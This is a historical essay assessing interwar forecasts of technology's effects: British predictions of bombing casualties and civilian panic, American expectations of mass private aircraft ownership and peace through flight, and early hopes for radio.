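By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments did not know where the figure of fifty casualties per ton had come from. They kept using it because it was easy to remember and because the Ministry of Health was in no position to argue with the Air Staff about bombs. Each department multiplied it by the latest estimate of bomb tonnage to work out its own needs. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1,000,000 and 2,800,000 hospital beds. The Home Office calculated that coffins would take 20 million square feet of timber a month, and considered mass graves and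 burning bodies in lime instead. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

At the end of 1938 the Home Office raised its estimate to 72 casualties per ton of bombs, based on a report that 42 tons had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona that March, during the Spanish Civil War. About six months later it received figures for nearly the whole war, in which 730 tons had fallen on Barcelona and caused 17.2 casualties per ton. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether all the planners saw these figures. British officials had twice held a figure, 16 in 1924 and 17.2 in 1939, close to the rate Titmuss later found for British cities. Both times they planned on a much higher rate taken from a few especially deadly raids.

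### Forecasts of panic

Officials were at least as worried about how the survivors would behave. The first committee on air-raid precautions concluded in 1924 that the effect on morale would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical damage. Part of its evidence was that as many as 300,000 Londoners had sheltered in Underground stations on one night in February 1918, when only a few slow aircraft were attacking. The committee took this as a sign of weak nerves, though it also seems a sensible response to an air raid.

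Jones (2016), in *Air raids and the crowd*, traces the fear that bombing would cause mass panic to the surgeon Wilfred Trotter, who argued that civilians in prolonged danger would turn into a panicking mob because they lacked an army's discipline. But Trotter also thought that giving civilians something to do and reducing class divisions would hold them together. Readers could therefore have used Trotter's book to forecast either panic or resilience, and Titmuss cites it as evidence that the British had great reserves of morale.

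In 1931 a committee on evacuation suggested putting a police cordon around London to prevent "a disorderly general flight". By 1938 the Commissioner of Police wanted about 17,000 regular troops and 20,000 reserve constables to control the exodus and prevent panic at stations. The Ministry of Health asked the India Office to recommend someone experienced in managing large crowds, and got a retired inspector-general of police.

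In October 1938, eighteen psychiatrists from London's teaching hospitals and clinics sent the Ministry of Health a report suggesting that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the government's estimates of dead and wounded, that meant three to four million cases of acute panic, hysteria and similar conditions in the first six months.

Titmuss found hardly anything in the files beyond "instinctive opinion" to support the fear that morale would collapse. The best evidence the Ministry received weighed against that fear. In May 1939 Professor Mira, a psychiatrist in Barcelona, reported that the civil war had brought no marked increase in acute mental illness and that hysteria was very rare, although injuries from reckless driving had increased greatly.

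### Baldwin and Churchill

Politicians gave the public similar warnings. Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader and a senior minister, told the House of Commons on 10 November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through" (transcribed by the historian Brett Holman on his blog, Airminded, 2007). He argued that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so defenders would have to divide the air over a town into sectors of up to hundreds of cubic miles. They could never, he said, put up enough fighters to find a few aircraft in that much cloud. He concluded that the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours.

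Baldwin's forecast was fairly accurate for night raids but wrong for day raids. *The Night Offensive Against London*, from the official history of Britain's air defences, describes how heavy daylight losses led the Germans to bomb mainly at night, when the guns and fighters of 1940 could do little to stop them. His argument about the sky failed for day raids largely because of radar, which nobody had developed when he spoke. Holman explains in Airminded's *Facing Armageddon* that defenders usually saw bombers only once they had crossed the coast, which by the late 1930s was about ten minutes' flight from London. Radar could detect them up to 120 miles out to sea, giving the fighters half an hour or more of warning.

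In a speech on 28 November 1934, Winston Churchill, then a backbencher, said that a week or ten days of intensive bombing would kill or maim at least 30,000 or 40,000 Londoners, and that three or four million people would flee into the countryside (Hansard, 1934). He promised to keep to understatement, and his casualty figure was lower than the Air Staff's assumptions implied. At 150 tons a day and fifty casualties per ton, ten days of bombing would have caused 75,000 casualties. But Churchill's figure was still much too high. In September 1940, the worst month of the war, bombs killed or seriously wounded about 16,000 people in the whole country.

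Churchill was arguing for an air force substantially stronger than Germany's. Twenty months earlier, according to the National Churchill Museum's *Churchill and the "Flying Peril," 1913-1955*, he had told the Commons that a country in an equal fight would not benefit from wasting its strength on non-combatants and open towns. The two statements are compatible, since he thought Britain was losing its equality in the air, but his emphasis had changed a good deal.

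### The bombs and the casualties

In *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss counts about 60,000 civilians killed in Britain during the war, 86,000 seriously injured and 149,000 slightly injured. The total of 295,000 in more than five years is about a sixth of what the committee had expected in sixty days. Jones cites another official history, by T. H. O'Brien, for a total of 146,777 killed or seriously injured. This matches Titmuss's figures almost exactly, but he and O'Brien both used government returns, so the match mainly rules out copying errors. Titmuss's appendix *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45* gives a separate count of 62,464 deaths, taken from death registrations. It is higher partly because it includes seamen and people who died of their injuries later.

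The weight of the bombs is much less certain. Titmuss's other appendix, *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45*, gives 8,200 tons for the London region in 1940 and 1941. Officials had calculated many of these tonnages by estimating the number of German flights and guessing the load each aircraft carried. The air-defence history's appendix *Tons of High Explosive aimed at United Kingdom Cities*, which is based on German records, gives 18,800 tons aimed at London in 71 major night raids between September 1940 and May 1941. Some of those bombs must have missed London, but according to the same history, the British tonnage estimates were too low.

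The table below uses both tonnages to break down the error, assuming that the whole forecast attack would fall on London. Total casualties in the London region in 1940 and 1941 were about 93,000.

| | 1937 forecast | Outcome, British tonnage | Outcome, German tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tons of bombs | 36,000 | 8,200 | 18,800 |
| Casualties per ton | 50 | 11 | 5 |
| Total casualties | 1,800,000 | 93,000 | 93,000 |

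The forecast casualty total was about 19 times too high. By British tonnage figures, the forecasters overestimated both the tonnage of bombs and the casualties per ton by a factor of about 4.4. By German figures, they expected about twice the tonnage aimed at London and ten times the casualties per ton. Titmuss's own estimate for night raids on large cities is 15 to 20 casualties per ton, which would make the forecast of 50 only about three times too high. The forecasters also expected the bombs to fall in two months, but the Germans took more than eight.

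The 18,800 tons dropped over those eight months averaged 75 tons a day, coincidentally the same rate that Lord Balfour, chairing the Committee of Imperial Defence, had given in 1922. But even with the right tonnage, assuming fifty casualties per ton would have produced a forecast of more than 900,000 casualties.

Single nights give a cleaner test of the forecast of fifty casualties per ton, because on some of them the weight of bombs was close to the expected daily amount. On 15 October 1940 the Germans aimed nearly 540 tons of high explosive at London, killing just over 400 people and seriously injuring nearly 900. The forecast rate would have meant 27,000 casualties, including 9,000 deaths. The heaviest casualties of any night came on 10–11 May 1941, when over 700 tons of high explosive fell, according to Historic England's *Church partially destroyed by bombing*. The forecast rate gives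 nearly 12,000 deaths for that night, but fewer than 6,500 Londoners died in air raids in all of 1941.

In Airminded's *The expected holocaust*, Holman compared a slightly different version of the forecast with the actual bombing. He concluded that the expected attack was about ten times more devastating than all the bombing of the war, and about a hundred times more intense than the worst month. The second ratio is nearer seventy on his own figures.

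### Two million people without homes

Titmuss concluded that the forecasters made the opposite mistake about houses, underestimating the damage a ton of high explosive would do to them. Before the war, a committee had expected bombing to destroy at least 500,000 houses in the first year and substantially damage one or two million more. The bombing was much lighter than expected, but by May 1944 the Germans had destroyed about 175,000 houses, made another 201,000 temporarily uninhabitable and damaged roughly three million others less badly, though some houses are counted twice. About 2,250,000 people had lost their homes, at least temporarily, by June 1941.

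The authorities had prepared for mass burials and crowd control, and had given little thought to survivors who were calm but homeless. They were taken by surprise partly because they knew so little about high explosive. Government scientists had studied gas for years, but the government had refused to pay for similar research on ordinary bombs.

One forecast made with better data gained a reputation for accuracy that it did not deserve. In June 1940 the physicist J. D. Bernal worked with F. Garwood to predict what 500 bombers would do to a typical English town, and they happened to choose Coventry. A government book of 1947 said that the later raid on Coventry had exactly confirmed their forecast of damage and casualties. Titmuss points out that only 330 bombers took part and that they dropped half the number of bombs Bernal and Garwood had assumed. If the damage still matched the forecast,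 each bomb did twice as much damage as they had predicted. Their forecast did not mention people made homeless.

### How Londoners behaved

The predicted mass panic did not happen. In *Argument of Strain*, Titmuss reports that fewer patients with neurotic illnesses came to hospitals and clinics during the raids of 1940–41. In a survey of over 28,000 psychiatric clinic cases from 1940 to 1942, only about 3% were connected with air raids. The suicide rate among women in 1941 was a fifth below its level in the mid-1930s, and convictions for drunkenness had halved by 1942. These last two figures are weak evidence on their own. Suicide had also fallen in neutral Sweden and Switzerland during the First World War, and many of the men who might have been convicted of drunkenness in England were away in the forces.

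The Air Staff's mistake about bombs doesn't excuse the psychiatrists' forecast, which was a ratio of three psychiatric cases to each physical casualty. With 295,000 physical casualties, that ratio would still have meant nearly 900,000 psychiatric cases. R. D. Gillespie, one of the psychiatrists, later said of their long discussions after the Munich crisis, "We might as well have saved our breath".

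Most people who left London did so before the bombing. Greater London lost 1,444,000 people, or 17% of its population, between the middle of 1939 and the end of that September. During the year that included the heavy raids, it lost 914,000, or 12%. In Plymouth, Hull and Merseyside, thousands of people walked out to the countryside each evening to sleep. Government investigators found that, apart from workers whose houses were seriously damaged, these people missed no more work than those who slept at home.

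Titmuss thought the psychiatrists had been wrong to reason from soldiers who broke down in the First World War. They assumed that civilians would do worse because they had no uniform, discipline or unit. But civilians could usually stay with their families, carry on with their ordinary jobs and decide whether to shelter or leave. The most common sign of psychological disturbance he found was bed-wetting among children, mainly those whom evacuation had separated from their families, and the experts had paid little attention to separation.

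Some illness certainly went unrecorded. According to Jones, Tom Harrisson, a founder of the social survey organisation Mass-Observation, argued in 1941 that frightened people went to bed and never saw a doctor. A psychiatrist at Guy's Hospital noticed more patients with unexplained physical symptoms, and a doctor near Bristol reported more indigestion. *Civilian Morale During the Second World War* (Jones, Woolven and colleagues, 2004) reviewed the evidence and found little sign that admissions for formal mental illness had risen appreciably, but left open the question of stress-related physical complaints. Historians such as Angus Calder have also argued that fear was more widespread than the official accounts admit. This is a good reason to distrust claims that bombing did people no psychological harm, but it does little to support the psychiatrists' forecast of millions of cases of acute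 panic and hysteria, which would have been hard to overlook.

### Should planners expect the worst?

Titmuss defended the officials by arguing that they had a duty to consider the worst that might happen. This is a fair defence of ordering too many hospital beds rather than too few. A worst case is also not a forecast, so it shouldn't be marked wrong merely because something milder happened. But by Titmuss's own account, officials sometimes came to treat these possibilities as facts. They also did not prepare for the worst in every respect, and made too little provision for people who lost their homes. Preparing for a collapse in morale had a further drawback, because it made the government wary of providing deep shelters, which it feared people would refuse to leave.

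The forecast may look worse than it was because it prompted preparations that saved lives, as people took shelter or left the city. A survey of several South London boroughs in December 1940 gives a rough idea of how much shelters helped. About half the people with a shelter close by were using it, and officials calculated that deaths and serious injuries would have fallen by half if everyone had, which implies that people in shelters faced about a third of the risk of people outside. In November 1940 about four Londoners in ten slept in some kind of shelter, which on these figures would have cut casualties by about a quarter. Without shelters, Titmuss's 15 to 20 casualties per ton might have been 20 to 27. That is still about half the official figure, which also came from raids in which hundreds of thousands of Londoners had taken cover.

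Evacuation also reduced casualties by leaving fewer people to hit. But even in parts of London with more than 40 people per acre, bombing in early 1941 caused only about 20 casualties per ton.

Holman's harder objection is that the Germans never attempted the attack the planners feared. A massive surprise raid in September 1939 would have hit people with no experience of bombing and emergency services that had never practised on a real fire. He doubts it would have knocked Britain out of the war but thinks it could have been much uglier than what happened in 1940. Towns did tend to cope worst with their first heavy raid. However, Germany did not have the air force for such an attack and was busy in Poland. When it did attack London, it flew from captured airfields in France and the Low Countries, much closer than the German bases the planners had assumed.

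Later raids elsewhere killed far more people. Holman gives a death toll of about 30,000 for the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. British and American aircraft dropped nearly 4,000 tons of bombs there, killing about eight people per ton, compared with the Air Staff's assumption of nearly 17. In Tokyo the following month, American bombers dropped about 1,700 tons, mostly incendiaries, and killed at least 80,000 people in one night, or nearly 50 per ton. Bombing could therefore exceed the Air Staff's rate, but in Tokyo it did so through fire on an enormous scale in a city built largely of wood, whereas the Air Staff had derived its rate mainly from high explosive. In 1934, Churchill had correctly called incendiary bombs the most dangerous form of air attack.

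### Who gained from the forecast, and who disagreed

The Air Staff had an obvious interest in a frightening casualty estimate because it had based its case for funding on the bomber. It also supplied the figures for the enemy's strength and Britain's defences, so other departments had little chance of checking its work.

Self-interest probably does not explain most of the error, because people who had no bombers were just as pessimistic. The Air Staff set its casualty rate in 1924 and did not change it; the Home Office raised it to 72. Psychiatrists expected more mental casualties than the government did. Lloyd's and the insurance companies, which might have earned premiums from the risk, decided in October 1936 not to cover it at all.

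Politicians who disagreed about air forces also accepted the forecast. Baldwin made his remark about the bomber in a speech on disarmament, when he wanted the world's air forces abolished if possible. *It's that quote again — II* (Holman, Airminded, 2019) shows that he later used the remark to argue for matching other countries' air forces, while Labour used it to argue that air forces were futile. Air-power enthusiasts also adopted his words to promote the bomber as a way of winning wars, according to *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (Air & Space Forces Magazine). Because both sides used the same prediction, few politicians had much to gain by questioning it.

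Lord Mottistone, a former soldier and minister, told the House of Lords on 14 November 1934 that the idea of annihilation from the air was "a complete delusion" (Hansard, *Defence Services*). He estimated that an enemy could drop at most 200 tons of bombs on the first day and kill 3,200 people. He said that bombers could terrify and destroy but could not subdue a country that had borne far heavier losses in the trenches, and that a man in the East End who saw his house burn down would want revenge rather than surrender.

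Mottistone was right about how people would behave, which the psychiatrists and most officials got wrong. He was no better than the Air Staff at estimating how deadly bombing would be, since he allowed for 16 deaths per ton and the official rate implied nearly 17. He also had reasons to play down the bomber. He was responsible for recruiting part-time soldiers in his county, and complained that young men saw no point in joining the army or navy if aircraft were going to decide the next war. Churchill replied that even these reassuring figures supported his own forecast, which was reasonable, because ten days at 3,200 deaths a day would have killed 32,000 people. Hansard records that in December Mottistone protested to the Lords about harsher comments in Lord Rothermere's newspapers. His judgement was not reliable in general, and in the same speech he said that not a single German, "from top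 to bottom", wanted to quarrel with England.

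## Civil aviation: a plane for every family, and peace through flight

While British officials were planning for bombers, many Americans expected aircraft to become as ordinary as cars. They imagined families keeping a plane in the garage, living deep in the country and flying to work. Internationalists in Britain and the United States hoped that flight would bind nations together, or that nations would hand over their aircraft to an international body. The forecast about families is easier to check, because governments register aircraft.

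### Forecasts of a plane in every garage

Alexander Graham Bell was predicting an "aerial motor car" in 1909, according to American Heritage's *An Airplane In Every Garage* (2025). In 1913 the Chicago businessman Harold McCormick was commuting in a flying boat that had cost him $7,000, when a car cost $500. Henry Ford announced a prototype "flying flivver" (slang for a cheap car) in 1926, but it had only one seat. Ford's friend Harry Brooks died when he crashed one at Miami in 1928, and Ford stopped making aircraft two years later.

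Logan's *Why Aren't We Flying Our Personal Airplanes to Hugo Gernsback's Country House?* quotes a forecast Gernsback made in September 1927, a few months after Charles Lindbergh flew the Atlantic. Gernsback predicted that within twenty years there would be far more planes than there were cars at the time, when the United States had about 20 million cars. He also expected an exodus from the cities and high prices for building plots on hilltops.

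Charles Coolidge Parlin, a researcher at the Curtis Publishing Company, made a more careful forecast in 1930 after touring the country for six months. Time reported that sixteen years earlier he had accurately predicted the car industry's mergers and business failures. He now expected 250,000 privately owned planes in ten years and a million in fifteen. Papers Past's *One Million Planes*, a New Zealand newspaper article from that July, gives the arithmetic. By 1945, 2,750,000 Americans would have incomes above £1,000 a year, then nearly $5,000. Excluding 40% for age, ill health and other reasons left 1,650,000 possible buyers. If half bought a plane, they would own 825,000, and businesses, airlines and flying clubs would bring the total to about a million.

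At the start of 1941 the United States had 26,013 civil aircraft of all kinds and only 69,829 licensed pilots, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1955* (1955). The Depression must have hurt sales, but it doesn't explain why there were still so few planes once Americans were prosperous again. In 1951 the whole civil fleet equaled less than 6% of Parlin's possible buyers. His weakest assumption, for which the article gives no evidence, was that half of them would buy.

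Extending the trend would not have worked any better. The number of civil aircraft rose from 2,740 at the start of 1928 to 10,680 at the start of 1932, and the same rate of growth would have produced about 230,000 by 1941. Extending trends worked well in Mullins's sample, but some of those trends, such as urban population, had been growing for generations. The few years of excitement after Lindbergh's flight were a much weaker basis for a forecast.

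The forecasts became bolder during the Second World War. The Ashburton Guardian's *Future of Aviation* (1943) reported that William Burden of the Commerce Department predicted 500,000 planes within a decade. In 1945 the *Saturday Evening Post* predicted between three and fifteen million personal planes after the war. The Civil Aeronautics Administration forecast 400,000 to two million within a decade of the war's end.

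| Forecast | Planes expected | Civil aircraft at the nearest available date | Too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gernsback, 1927, for 1947 | Over 20 million | 92,809 (1951) | Over 200 |
| Parlin, 1930, for 1940 | 250,000 | 26,013 (1941) | Nearly 10 |
| Parlin, 1930, for 1945 | 1,000,000 | 92,809 (1951) | At least 10 |
| Burden, 1943, for 1953 | 500,000 | 91,102 (1954) | 5 |
| *Saturday Evening Post*, 1945, for after the war | 3 to 15 million | 91,800 (1955) | 33 to 163 |
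| Civil Aeronautics Administration, 1945, for 1955 | 400,000 to 2 million | 91,800 (1955) | 4 to 22 |

These comparisons flatter the forecasters, because the totals include airliners and, in the 1950s, more than 30,000 aircraft that nobody was flying.

Sales of personal planes in 1946 briefly seemed to support the optimists. Americans bought 33,254 that year, and Macy's department store in New York sold them on the same floor as girdles and socks. Sales then fell by half in 1947 and by half again in 1948. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, the government was paying for veterans to learn to fly, so the biggest customers were the businesses that trained them. The 1946 sales were therefore mostly the effect of a subsidy rather than evidence of demand from families.

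The helicopter designer Igor Sikorsky predicted in *The Atlantic* in 1942 that people alive ten years after the war would use "hundreds of short-run helicopter bus services", as quoted by Lovejoy in *The Coming Air Age*. He also described personal helicopters that would fit in a large garage and be easier to drive than cars. The bus company Greyhound planned a helicopter fleet, and Sikorsky worked on the design, according to Smithsonian Magazine. But New York's first scheduled helicopter passenger service began only in 1953, when Time reported that city councils were still planning heliports. Two years later, only a handful of American cities had such a service.

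### What people knew about the obstacles

Forecasters could have known about most of the obstacles. The American Historical Association's *Will There Be a Plane in Every Garage?* (1945), a discussion pamphlet for soldiers, estimated from pre-war prices that a $2,000 plane flown 100 hours a year would cost about $1,000 a year to run, or $9,000 over seven years including the purchase. For that money a family could buy and run three or four good cars, one after another. The pamphlet also noted that a plane could be used for a long trip, such as St. Louis to Buffalo, but not for short ones like taking the children to school.

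These two problems made each other worse. The Aerospace Industries Association later estimated that a four-seat plane cost $2,264 a year in hangar rent, insurance and depreciation, plus $4.17 for each hour in the air. An owner who flew 1,000 hours a year paid about 5 cents a mile, but one who flew 100 hours paid about 21 cents. A plane was therefore cheap only for someone who flew almost every day, and few families had anywhere to fly that often.

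The need for landing space was equally well known. Time's *Vertical Flight*, an early report on helicopters, called it the big drawback of private planes. Pilots had known that bad weather was a problem since the first airmail flights, and cheap light aircraft lacked the instruments that made flying in cloud reasonably safe.

Designers worried about the training pilots needed and tried to eliminate most of it. In 1931 Fred Weick, a government engineer, began working in his spare time on the Ercoupe, a two-seater that would not spin. He removed the rudder pedals so that the pilot could steer the plane with a wheel, like a car. Beginners loved it, but if a gust lifted one wing during a landing, the pilot could not level the plane without also turning it, which could be fatal close to the ground.

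Noise was probably the hardest problem to foresee, since a single plane overhead was still a treat. Ogburn's remark about cars also applies to planes, because the nuisance would have come from thousands of them over the same suburb. American Heritage describes Americans as blind to the danger of crowded skies, although a government official joked in 1930 that aerial traffic police would soon hand out tickets.

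People knew about these problems but were not pessimistic, because engineers had solved similar ones for the car. Engineers solved several of them for the aeroplane too, but each solution tended to make something else worse. The safest prototypes the government bought in the 1930s were slow and responded sluggishly to their controls. An autogiro (an early relative of the helicopter) that could also drive on roads got round the shortage of landing fields, but it cruised at only 25 miles an hour on the ground, half the speed a Ford sedan could manage with ease. The helicopter needed hardly any landing space, but it was noisy, inefficient and relatively unsafe. Forecasters who considered the obstacles one at a time could easily have concluded that each was temporary.

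### People who sold aircraft and people who did not

Government officials were sometimes more optimistic about aircraft than the people who sold them. In November 1933 Eugene Vidal, who ran the federal Bureau of Air Commerce, announced that the government would spend half a million dollars to produce an all-metal "poor man's airplane" costing $700. The manufacturers had good reason to work out the cost, since they would have had to build the plane. They thought the price absurd because the metal alone would cost $360. They were right, and nobody built the plane at that price.

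Vidal had tested demand by asking about 34,000 licensed pilots, student fliers and mechanics whether they were interested, and most of the replies were favourable. But these people already flew or worked on planes, so their answers were very weak evidence of demand among the millions of car drivers he also hoped to reach.

Sellers made less careful claims about products that nobody could yet order. The Dominion's *Improved Helicopter* (1942) reports that Eugene Wilson, president of Sikorsky's parent company, said a helicopter could have the body of a small car and serve its owner as both car and plane. In 1951 *Popular Mechanics* reported the inventor Stanley Hiller's view that his two-seat jet helicopter was virtually foolproof. The magazine said the helicopter was already in production and that civilians would get theirs once the Korean War allowed.

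Air-taxi companies have repeated the pattern. When Joby and Archer went public around 2021, each projected more than $2 billion in air-taxi revenue by 2026, according to The Air Current. In 2026 no electric air taxi was carrying paying passengers in San Francisco or New Delhi, cities that Uber had used to promote the idea ten years earlier. Helicopter makers are among the harshest critics, although they have a rival product to protect. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Forecast Overview (2026–2046)* (2026) says it is still unclear when services will begin.

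Even forecasters with no aircraft to sell were often too optimistic. Gernsback, Parlin and the *Saturday Evening Post* made some of the largest numerical errors in the table, and all three worked in publishing, where an exciting future attracts readers and advertisers. The Civil Aeronautics Administration had to promote aviation as well as regulate it. The soldiers' pamphlet did better. It reported predictions of 20,000 to 450,400 private planes within five or ten years of the war, and described them as guesses. The outcome fell inside that range, which is not very impressive when the top is more than twenty times the bottom, but the *Post* and the Civil Aeronautics Administration also gave wide ranges and both missed.

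### Ogburn and the birth rate

Ogburn's *The Social Effects of Aviation* (1946), which he wrote with the help of Jean Adams and Gilfillan, was the most careful forecast of the period. Ogburn started from what ordinary people were thinking and feeling, whereas Vidal had asked people in aviation. Hardly anyone noticed the book when it came out, but Dominick Pisano, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, praises it in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Social and Cultural History of Aviation and Spaceflight* for its restraint at a time of misguided optimism.

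The Society for the History of Technology describes his method as listing the uses of an invention and then tracing the further effects of each, which he expected to weaken as the chain grew longer. He did this for 21 areas of life, including religion, crime, farming and international relations. He began with population, and wrote that aviation would probably reduce the number of births "slightly". The sociologist Daniel Bell, whom Caslon Analytics' *forecasting* quotes, was astonished by this prediction.

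Ogburn reasoned that some couples had put off having a child so that they could afford a car, and that some would likewise have smaller families to afford a plane, which would also be expensive to buy and run. Each step is plausible, and he rightly thought the final effect would be small. But the prediction depended on a great many families buying planes, which the comparison with the car made easy to assume. Cars are also a doubtful explanation for falling births, because the American birth rate had been falling for about a century before cars went on sale.

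Aircraft ownership could have had little effect on the number of births. In 1955 Americans had 29,260 aircraft of the kind used for both business and pleasure. If each had led its owner to have one fewer child, the total reduction over all the years of ownership would have been, by a rough calculation, less than 1% of one year's births. Births actually rose, from about 3.4 million in 1946 to 4.3 million in 1957, while families were buying more cars than ever. Ogburn's forecast is almost impossible to disprove if read literally, since someone probably did choose a plane over a baby, but it was useless as a guide to what aviation would do to American families.

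He was right mainly in keeping his forecasts moderate. He resisted the industry's expectations when a federal agency was predicting up to two million planes, and he didn't claim that flying would transform family life. Recreation, another of his 21 areas, was a good choice, as holiday resorts later showed. He also had the idea needed to predict that family planes would fail. A year later he explained how a cheap substitute could keep the radio newspaper out of people's homes, and the car was a cheap substitute for a plane on nearly every trip a family made.

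### An air force for the League of Nations

Hopes for peace through flight took two main forms, which *World police for world peace* (2009) describes as distinct but usually linked. One was to put civil aviation under international control. The other was to create an international air force, probably under the League of Nations, to which countries would give up command of some or all of their military aircraft. One reason supporters wanted both was that airlines could convert their planes into bombers, so abolishing air forces alone would have given an advantage to the country with the most airliners.

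The historian Waqar Zaidi has traced these plans from 1920 to 1950. Some went as far as international ownership of aircraft and airfields (Zaidi, *Technological Internationalism and World Order*). British thinking became more radical in the early 1930s (Zaidi 2021, *The Shape of Things to Come*), and people debated the plans at the Geneva Disarmament Conference of 1932 and in groups such as the League of Nations Union. Some welcomed an international air force as the beginning of a world state, and others feared it for the same reason.

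The failure of these plans should not count as a failed forecast, since a person can propose something without expecting governments to agree. But the plans rested on two predictions. The first was that aircraft in national hands would make war catastrophic. War did come, and bombers killed hundreds of thousands of people, though far fewer in Britain than officials had expected. The second was that international airlines would unite the world through trade and communication. Nobody can check this, because no government gave up its airlines.

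Flight did not dissolve borders by itself, as some people had expected. *Wings for Peace* (Zaidi, 2021) describes the wide variety of visions for post-war aviation that delegates still held at the Chicago conference of 1944. But the convention they signed confirmed that every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the air above its territory. A foreign airline needs a government's permission to run a scheduled service across its border, so aircraft gave governments another border to control. After August 1945, internationalists turned to atomic energy. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021) attributes the plan's failure to the arms race and the Cold War.

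A more modest forecast, from July 1945, has lasted better. An article in the first issue of *The World Today*, the magazine of the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, announced that "the ocean barriers are down". Philps (2015), in *How we saw the future of flying in 1945*, judged the article surprisingly astute about technology but less so about the airline business. The war had left trained crews, the jet engine and runways built on deserts and coral islands. These removed the physical barriers to travel, but passport and customs controls remained.

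### What air travel changed

Americans did fly in enormous numbers, but as passengers. Burden predicted five times too many planes, but he also predicted 20 million passengers a year, and American airlines were carrying roughly 30 million by 1953. Kruggel's *Air Travel* gives totals of 3 million in 1940, 55 million in 1956 and 638 million in 2000. The last figure is more than twice the population, so it must count trips rather than people. Small planes were also widely used, though seldom as family transport. In 1954 business aircraft flew more hours than the airlines did.

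Jets cut the journey from New York to London from twelve hours to six, and by 1965 they carried 95% of transatlantic travellers. Cheap flights later filled the hotels of Las Vegas and Orlando, and let people visit faraway relatives and customers. In the 1960s, though, passengers were still mainly wealthy people and business travellers, partly because the government kept fares high. Flying became ordinary only after Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, about twenty years after the first American jet airliner, the Boeing 707, entered service. Ogburn's theory of cultural lag describes this kind of delay. To predict when most Americans would fly, a forecaster needed to predict the change in the law.

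Kruggel also suggests that flying may have helped Americans see themselves as part of a larger world. This is plausible but very hard to measure, because television and motorways arrived in the same decades.

Air travel did much less to change where people live. Millions of Americans left the cities, as Gernsback had predicted, but they went by car and did not go far. American Heritage found people living as the forecasters had imagined at Casa de Aero, Illinois, about forty miles from Chicago. Most of the breadwinners there were airline pilots, and the thirty-two families kept planes in garages attached to their houses and flew to work from a private airstrip.

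## Radio: education, peace and propaganda

Radio reached far more homes than the family plane did. By 1940 more than four in five American households had a set, so slow sales can't explain wrong forecasts about its effects. But the companies that first developed radio had expected to sell something quite different.

### From private messages to broadcasting

Guglielmo Marconi expected his customers to be navies and shipping companies that wanted to reach their ships at sea, according to OLLI's *History of Communications Media*. Anyone with a receiver could overhear the messages, which was a defect in a private telegraph service. The industry took about twenty years to see this as a selling point, although a few people experimented with broadcasting earlier. The engineer Reginald Fessenden put on a Christmas programme in 1906, which *American Broadcasting* (Lichty and Topping, 1975) calls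 the first voice broadcast.

Regular broadcasting started almost as a hobby. In 1919 Frank Conrad, an engineer at Westinghouse, began transmitting music and baseball games from Pittsburgh, and his popularity led to the first American station, KDKA, in 1920. By 1923 there were more than 500 stations (Russo, 2020, *Mass Media and Cultural Homogenization*). Most owners did not expect to make money from broadcasting itself. Manufacturers wanted to sell sets, while newspapers and department stores wanted publicity.

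David Sarnoff of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) is the best-known person to have predicted home radio. He later said he had proposed a "radio music box" for the home in 1915, though historians doubt the date. In 1920 he predicted that a million of them would sell within three years, for $75 million. RCA's sales of home radio equipment from 1922 to 1924 came to slightly more than $75 million. This is one of the most accurate numerical forecasts of the period. However, Sarnoff was predicting sales, and he had both an interest in making the forecast and some power to bring it about.

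### What people hoped and feared

Many people expected radio to bring a university into every home. J. C. Stobart of the BBC proposed a "wireless university" in 1926, and American colleges were already running their own stations. They and other educational bodies obtained about 200 licences between 1921 and 1936, but held only 38 at the start of 1937. Commercial stations wanted their frequencies, and colleges found broadcasting expensive. Britain's Open University finally began teaching in 1971, using BBC programmes. It also gave its students printed courses and tutors who marked their work, which radio could not provide.

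Others thought radio would hurt newspapers or at least keep them honest. Robert La Follette, who ran for president in 1924, said that even the most reactionary papers would fear to twist facts that thousands of their readers had heard directly. The magazine Radio Broadcast (1925) predicted that instant news would widely influence the press, whose extra editions had once seemed remarkable. Newspaper publishers were worried enough to press the networks in 1933 into agreeing to broadcast only two short news bulletins a day, but the agreement soon broke down.

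Radio did take over much of the news. Polls cited in Strömberg's *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending* (1999) found that 70% of Americans relied on it for daily news in 1937, and that more voters named radio than newspapers as their main source in the 1940 campaign. But daily newspaper circulation still rose, from about 28 million in 1920 to 41 million in 1940 and 54 million in 1950. The extra edition mostly disappeared, so the magazine's modest forecast was right. La Follette's forecast is nearly impossible to check, because nobody measured how often newspapers twisted the facts before and after radio arrived.

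The most ambitious hopes were for national unity and world peace. In *Collier's* in 1922, the journalist Stanley Frost imagined radio spreading understanding between regions and giving Americans common ideals. In the bulletin *Education by Radio* in 1933, a writer named Alderman described it as a national people's theatre that would let leaders address everyone and would deal a "death blow" to isolation. Marconi had thought radio would make war inconceivable, and in 1927 the BBC adopted the motto "Nation shall speak peace unto nation". By 1936 the League of Nations had drawn up a treaty against broadcasts that incited war, but Germany, Italy and Japan did not sign it.

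Some politicians worried about who would control broadcasting. During a 1926 debate on radio regulation, the Texas congressman Luther Johnson warned that American thought and politics would be "largely at the mercy of those who operate these stations". Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, already controlled every German station when he predicted in August 1933 that radio would be to the twentieth century what the press had been to the nineteenth.

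### The 1933 list of 150 effects

Ogburn and Gilfillan tried to be more systematic, listing 150 social effects of radio in *Recent social trends in the United States* (1933), the report of the President's Research Committee on Social Trends. The effects range from a decline in regional differences to an advantage for contraltos, whose voices the equipment transmitted better than sopranos'. Lichty and Topping reprint the list.

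Ogburn and Gilfillan divided one entry, "interest in sports increased", into fifteen more to show how far the effects could branch out. They expected broadcasts of big football games to draw attention away from smaller ones, glorify the leading coaches and raise their salaries. In most American states the highest-paid public employee is now a college coach, though television money explains far more of this than radio does.

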